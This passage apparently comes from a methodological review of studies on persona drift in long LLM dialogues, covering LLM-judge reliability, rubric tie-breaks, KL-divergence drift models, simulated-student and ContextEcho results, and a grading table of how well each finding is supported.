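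The rubric makes the explanation harder to accept. If most pairs were equally accurate, the tie-break on character would have decided most of the general verdicts. The general win rate should then have fallen as the models lost their characters, but it rose. Either accuracy improved enough to outweigh the loss of character, or the judge did not apply the tie-break as written.

A second human rater would help show whether the judge is poor or the pairs are difficult. If two people also agree on only 58% of pairs, the pairs are hard to judge, but if they agree on 85%, the problem is the judge. Both raters should be able to call a tie. If 80% of pairs are ties, the researchers would need to label about 500 to get 100 with a clear winner.

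### Three details of the design

Under the rubric, if two general answers are also equally true to the character, the judge should mark them as tied and "select Response A by default". The order is random, so this default pulls the score towards 50% without favouring the tested model. It also weakens the researchers' explanation, because the human rater used the same rubric. If the judge and the rater both followed the default, they would have agreed on every pair they both considered tied.

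The stored verdicts could show how often the judge fell back on A. If A wins 60% of all verdicts even though the order is random, the judge picked A regardless of content on about 20% of pairs. Ordinary position bias would produce the same excess, so this check measures the fallback and the bias together.

The second detail is whether the judge was given the dialogue history. The printed template has fields for the instruction, the two replies and the rubric, but none for the history. If the judge was given only the test question, its task was the same at round 0 and round 102, so a longer prompt can't have made it less accurate. But it also couldn't detect Gaston contradicting what he had said about his childhood 60 rounds earlier. If the researchers put the history in the instruction field, the judge could detect such contradictions, but it had to process up to 110,000 tokens by the end,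 and its accuracy might have fallen as the history grew.

The template has no separate field for the character's description either, although both rubrics refer to "the assigned character". This matters most for the no-persona model, which has no assigned character. If the judge used the same rubric and compared this model's plain replies with in-character references, the replies would have lost every tie-break on character. The no-persona win rate would then be too low, and a persona would reduce accuracy more than the study suggests. If the judge used a different rubric or plain references, the persona and no-persona win rates are not on the same scale. Either way, the finding that persona replies eventually reached the no-persona level is hard to interpret. The code and data are public, according to the paper, so readers should be able to settle these questions by checking the code that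 builds the judge's prompts.

Third, each condition has only two dialogues, which use the same user messages in different orders. Apart from the problem of shared histories, this gives the late cut points the least variety. Two random orders share about one message on average after 11 rounds, and all of them after 102. Plotting the two orders separately would at least show how much the order matters, without new data.

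### Results that do not depend on the comparisons

IFBench results, which are checked by a program, support the claim that a persona makes models worse at following precise instructions, but not the claim that it raises general win rates. They also support the claim that a persona hurts larger models less. Each step up in model size narrowed the gap between the persona and no-persona conditions by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.2).

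The refusal results rely on Selene Mini, but it matched the human rater on 49 of 50 items. Even if its true accuracy were 90%, near the bottom of the interval, random errors could not have produced the increase in refusals of harmful requests from roughly 60% to 90%.

The analysis of word patterns doesn't use a judge, so it is good evidence that the models' wording moved towards their default. However, wording is only part of playing a character.

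### Human ratings and preferences in a role-play

Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, asked people to judge a model's role-play round by round. They used a negotiation exercise from a company that makes communication training software, in which a human author had written the lines for a scripted character. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote an alternative to each of 23 lines, given the scenario, the conversation so far and the next scripted statement.

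The 38 participants each worked through about half of the conversation. In each round they saw both lines in random order and chose the one that fitted better. Afterwards they rated every line on six criteria, including naturalness and overall quality.

On a five-point scale, overall quality ratings for the model's lines fell by 0.029 points per round relative to those for the human-written lines (p = 0.001), or about 0.6 points from the first round to the last. Part of this relative decline arose because the human-written lines improved, so the model's own ratings fell by less than this.

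The choices did not show a significant trend (p = 0.504). Most participants preferred the human-written line in 20 of the 23 rounds, but with about 19 people per round, the model's share varied from 5% (one person) in round 12 to 68% (13 people) in round 19.

Preferences may still have changed. The fitted win rate fell by about one percentage point per round, which would add up to some 20 points if real. The test for a trend used only 23 percentages, while the analysis of the ratings used 874 individual scores. A win rate can therefore look flat while finer ratings of the same replies show a decline.

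Lu and colleagues then tested whether Gemini 2.0 Flash could replace the human judges. It compared each pair 50 times, and the share of its verdicts favouring the model correlated at 0.66 with the human share. Its ratings were less dependable. Without examples, their correlation with human ratings of overall quality was 0.63 for the human-written lines but zero for the model's lines, which were the ones being tested. The combined correlation of 0.52 would hide this failure. Adding six rated examples raised the combined correlation to 0.66.

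On three further scenarios of more than 30 rounds each, Gemini's ratings again suggested that the model did worse as the dialogue went on, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.067). Gemini's pairwise choices showed no significant trend. Only one small model wrote the lines, so these results are weak evidence of how a current model would do. They are more useful as a warning that ratings and comparisons can lead to different conclusions even when the judges are people.

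### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing with each round. They avoid the problem of judging replies by comparing probabilities. At each round, the tested model and GPT-4.1 read the same conversation, and the researchers measure how much their predictions for the next words differ:

$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \parallel p_t)$$

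Here $q_t$ is the tested model's set of probabilities and $p_t$ is GPT-4.1's. The divergence $D_t$ is 0 if the two sets are identical. Three older open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, either rewrote a passage under increasingly conflicting instructions or played customers with fixed goals. In both tasks, the divergence fluctuated but did not steadily increase.

To estimate the stable level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one round to the next:

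$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}$$

Pure noise would also produce the negative $b$ that they read as a force pulling the model back whenever it strays too far. If each round's divergence is a fresh random draw around an average $\mu$, a high value will usually be followed by a lower one. The expected change is $\mu - D_t$, so $b$ is −1. The published slopes without reminders are −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43, which can be explained without a restoring force.

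The fit could also miss a slow increase. If the average divergence rose each round by a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, $b$ would still be about −0.8 over the seven changes in an eight-round conversation. Over 100 rounds, the same rise would add up to 25 standard deviations.

The conversations lasted only about eight to ten rounds, so they ended before round 11, the persona study's first cut point after the start. GPT-4.1 also read the growing history, though it could still see the original goal. A constant gap between two models doesn't show that either one's behavior stayed the same.

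The evidence for reminders is somewhat better. In the customer tasks, restating the goal at rounds 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a model judge's scores by 16% to 27%. In the rewriting task, however, the estimated stable level for the 70-billion-parameter Llama rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

### Evidence from newer models

Leins and colleagues found that drift in simulated students with ADHD had not levelled off by round 14. Without reminders, the average symptom score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 54. They suggest that a customer's task keeps bringing up the goal, while a friendly chat about school doesn't restate the student's persona. The two studies also measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other.

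The decline was fastest at the start. After the second rating, the fitted rate was 2.4 points per interval. Working back from the final score at that rate implies a fall of about 8 points in the first interval. A test that takes its first measurement after ten rounds could miss much of the loss.

The judges in this study read only the latest four messages each time, so longer prompts can't explain the decline. They agreed closely with one another (single-judge reliability was 0.90, where 1 is perfect). But the four judges were the same models that played the students, and their agreement doesn't show that people would give similar scores. A friend who changes the subject could also leave the student fewer chances to show symptoms. The study covered only moderate and strong symptoms, because earlier work had found little drift in milder personas.

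*ContextEcho* shows how much a drift result can depend on the judge. The benchmark places questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" after parts of real coding sessions and after meaningless filler of the same length. A lower score after the real session counts as drift away from the usual assistant manner. Across 57 sessions, the main judge's scores showed an average drift of 0.165 points on a scale from 0 to 3. When five families of judges scored the replies, their results differed even in direction, and the combined estimate was only about 1% of the scale.

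Judges from all five families agreed in finding more drift in Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 than in Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. The researchers also used checks that need no judge, such as whether a model that should output a single command adds anything else. On one long session, the four Anthropic models tested broke this rule more often after the real history, and several models from other companies wrote much longer replies. The evidence that long sessions change behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular amount of drift.

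Most of the drift in these sessions was already present at the first measurement, and drift declined slightly afterwards. An extension in September 2026 found large differences among newer models. Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 drifted almost not at all, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

Another way to avoid a judge is to measure a model's internal activity. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks activity along a direction that separates a model's usual assistant persona from other characters. In conversations of up to 15 rounds, three models stayed close to the assistant persona during coding and writing, but moved much further from it when the user discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI. If ordinary tasks keep a model close to its default persona, they might also pull a model with an assigned character back towards that default, as the persona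 study's ratings suggest. The paper didn't test this, because its models had no assigned character in these conversations.

### How well each finding is supported

| Finding | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models sound less like their characters in long dialogues | Well supported | Word patterns, ratings and character-specific comparisons agree, and newer models also lose assigned personas |
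| Models with a persona refuse more harmful requests as dialogues lengthen | Well supported | The change is large, and the judge detected refusals almost perfectly |
| A persona makes models worse at following precise instructions | Well supported | A program checked the answers |
| Models return to their default behaviour | Plausible | Wording and personality scores move that way, but the default can also drift |
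| Characters fade faster during tasks than during interviews | Plausible | Ratings support it, but character-specific win rates do not |
| Larger models stay in character better | Plausible | The effect is large, but the evidence comes from three pairs of models and Gemini |
| Character-specific win rates fall by about 15 points | Direction plausible, size not shown | The judge was better than chance, but its errors probably favoured the tested models |
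| Models get better at general tasks as the persona fades | Not shown | The judge's agreement with a person could be chance, and IFBench shows no such rise |
| Drift either levels off or keeps growing up to round 100 | Not shown | The evidence for a stable level covers about ten rounds, and the persona study used one set of messages for each type of dialogue |
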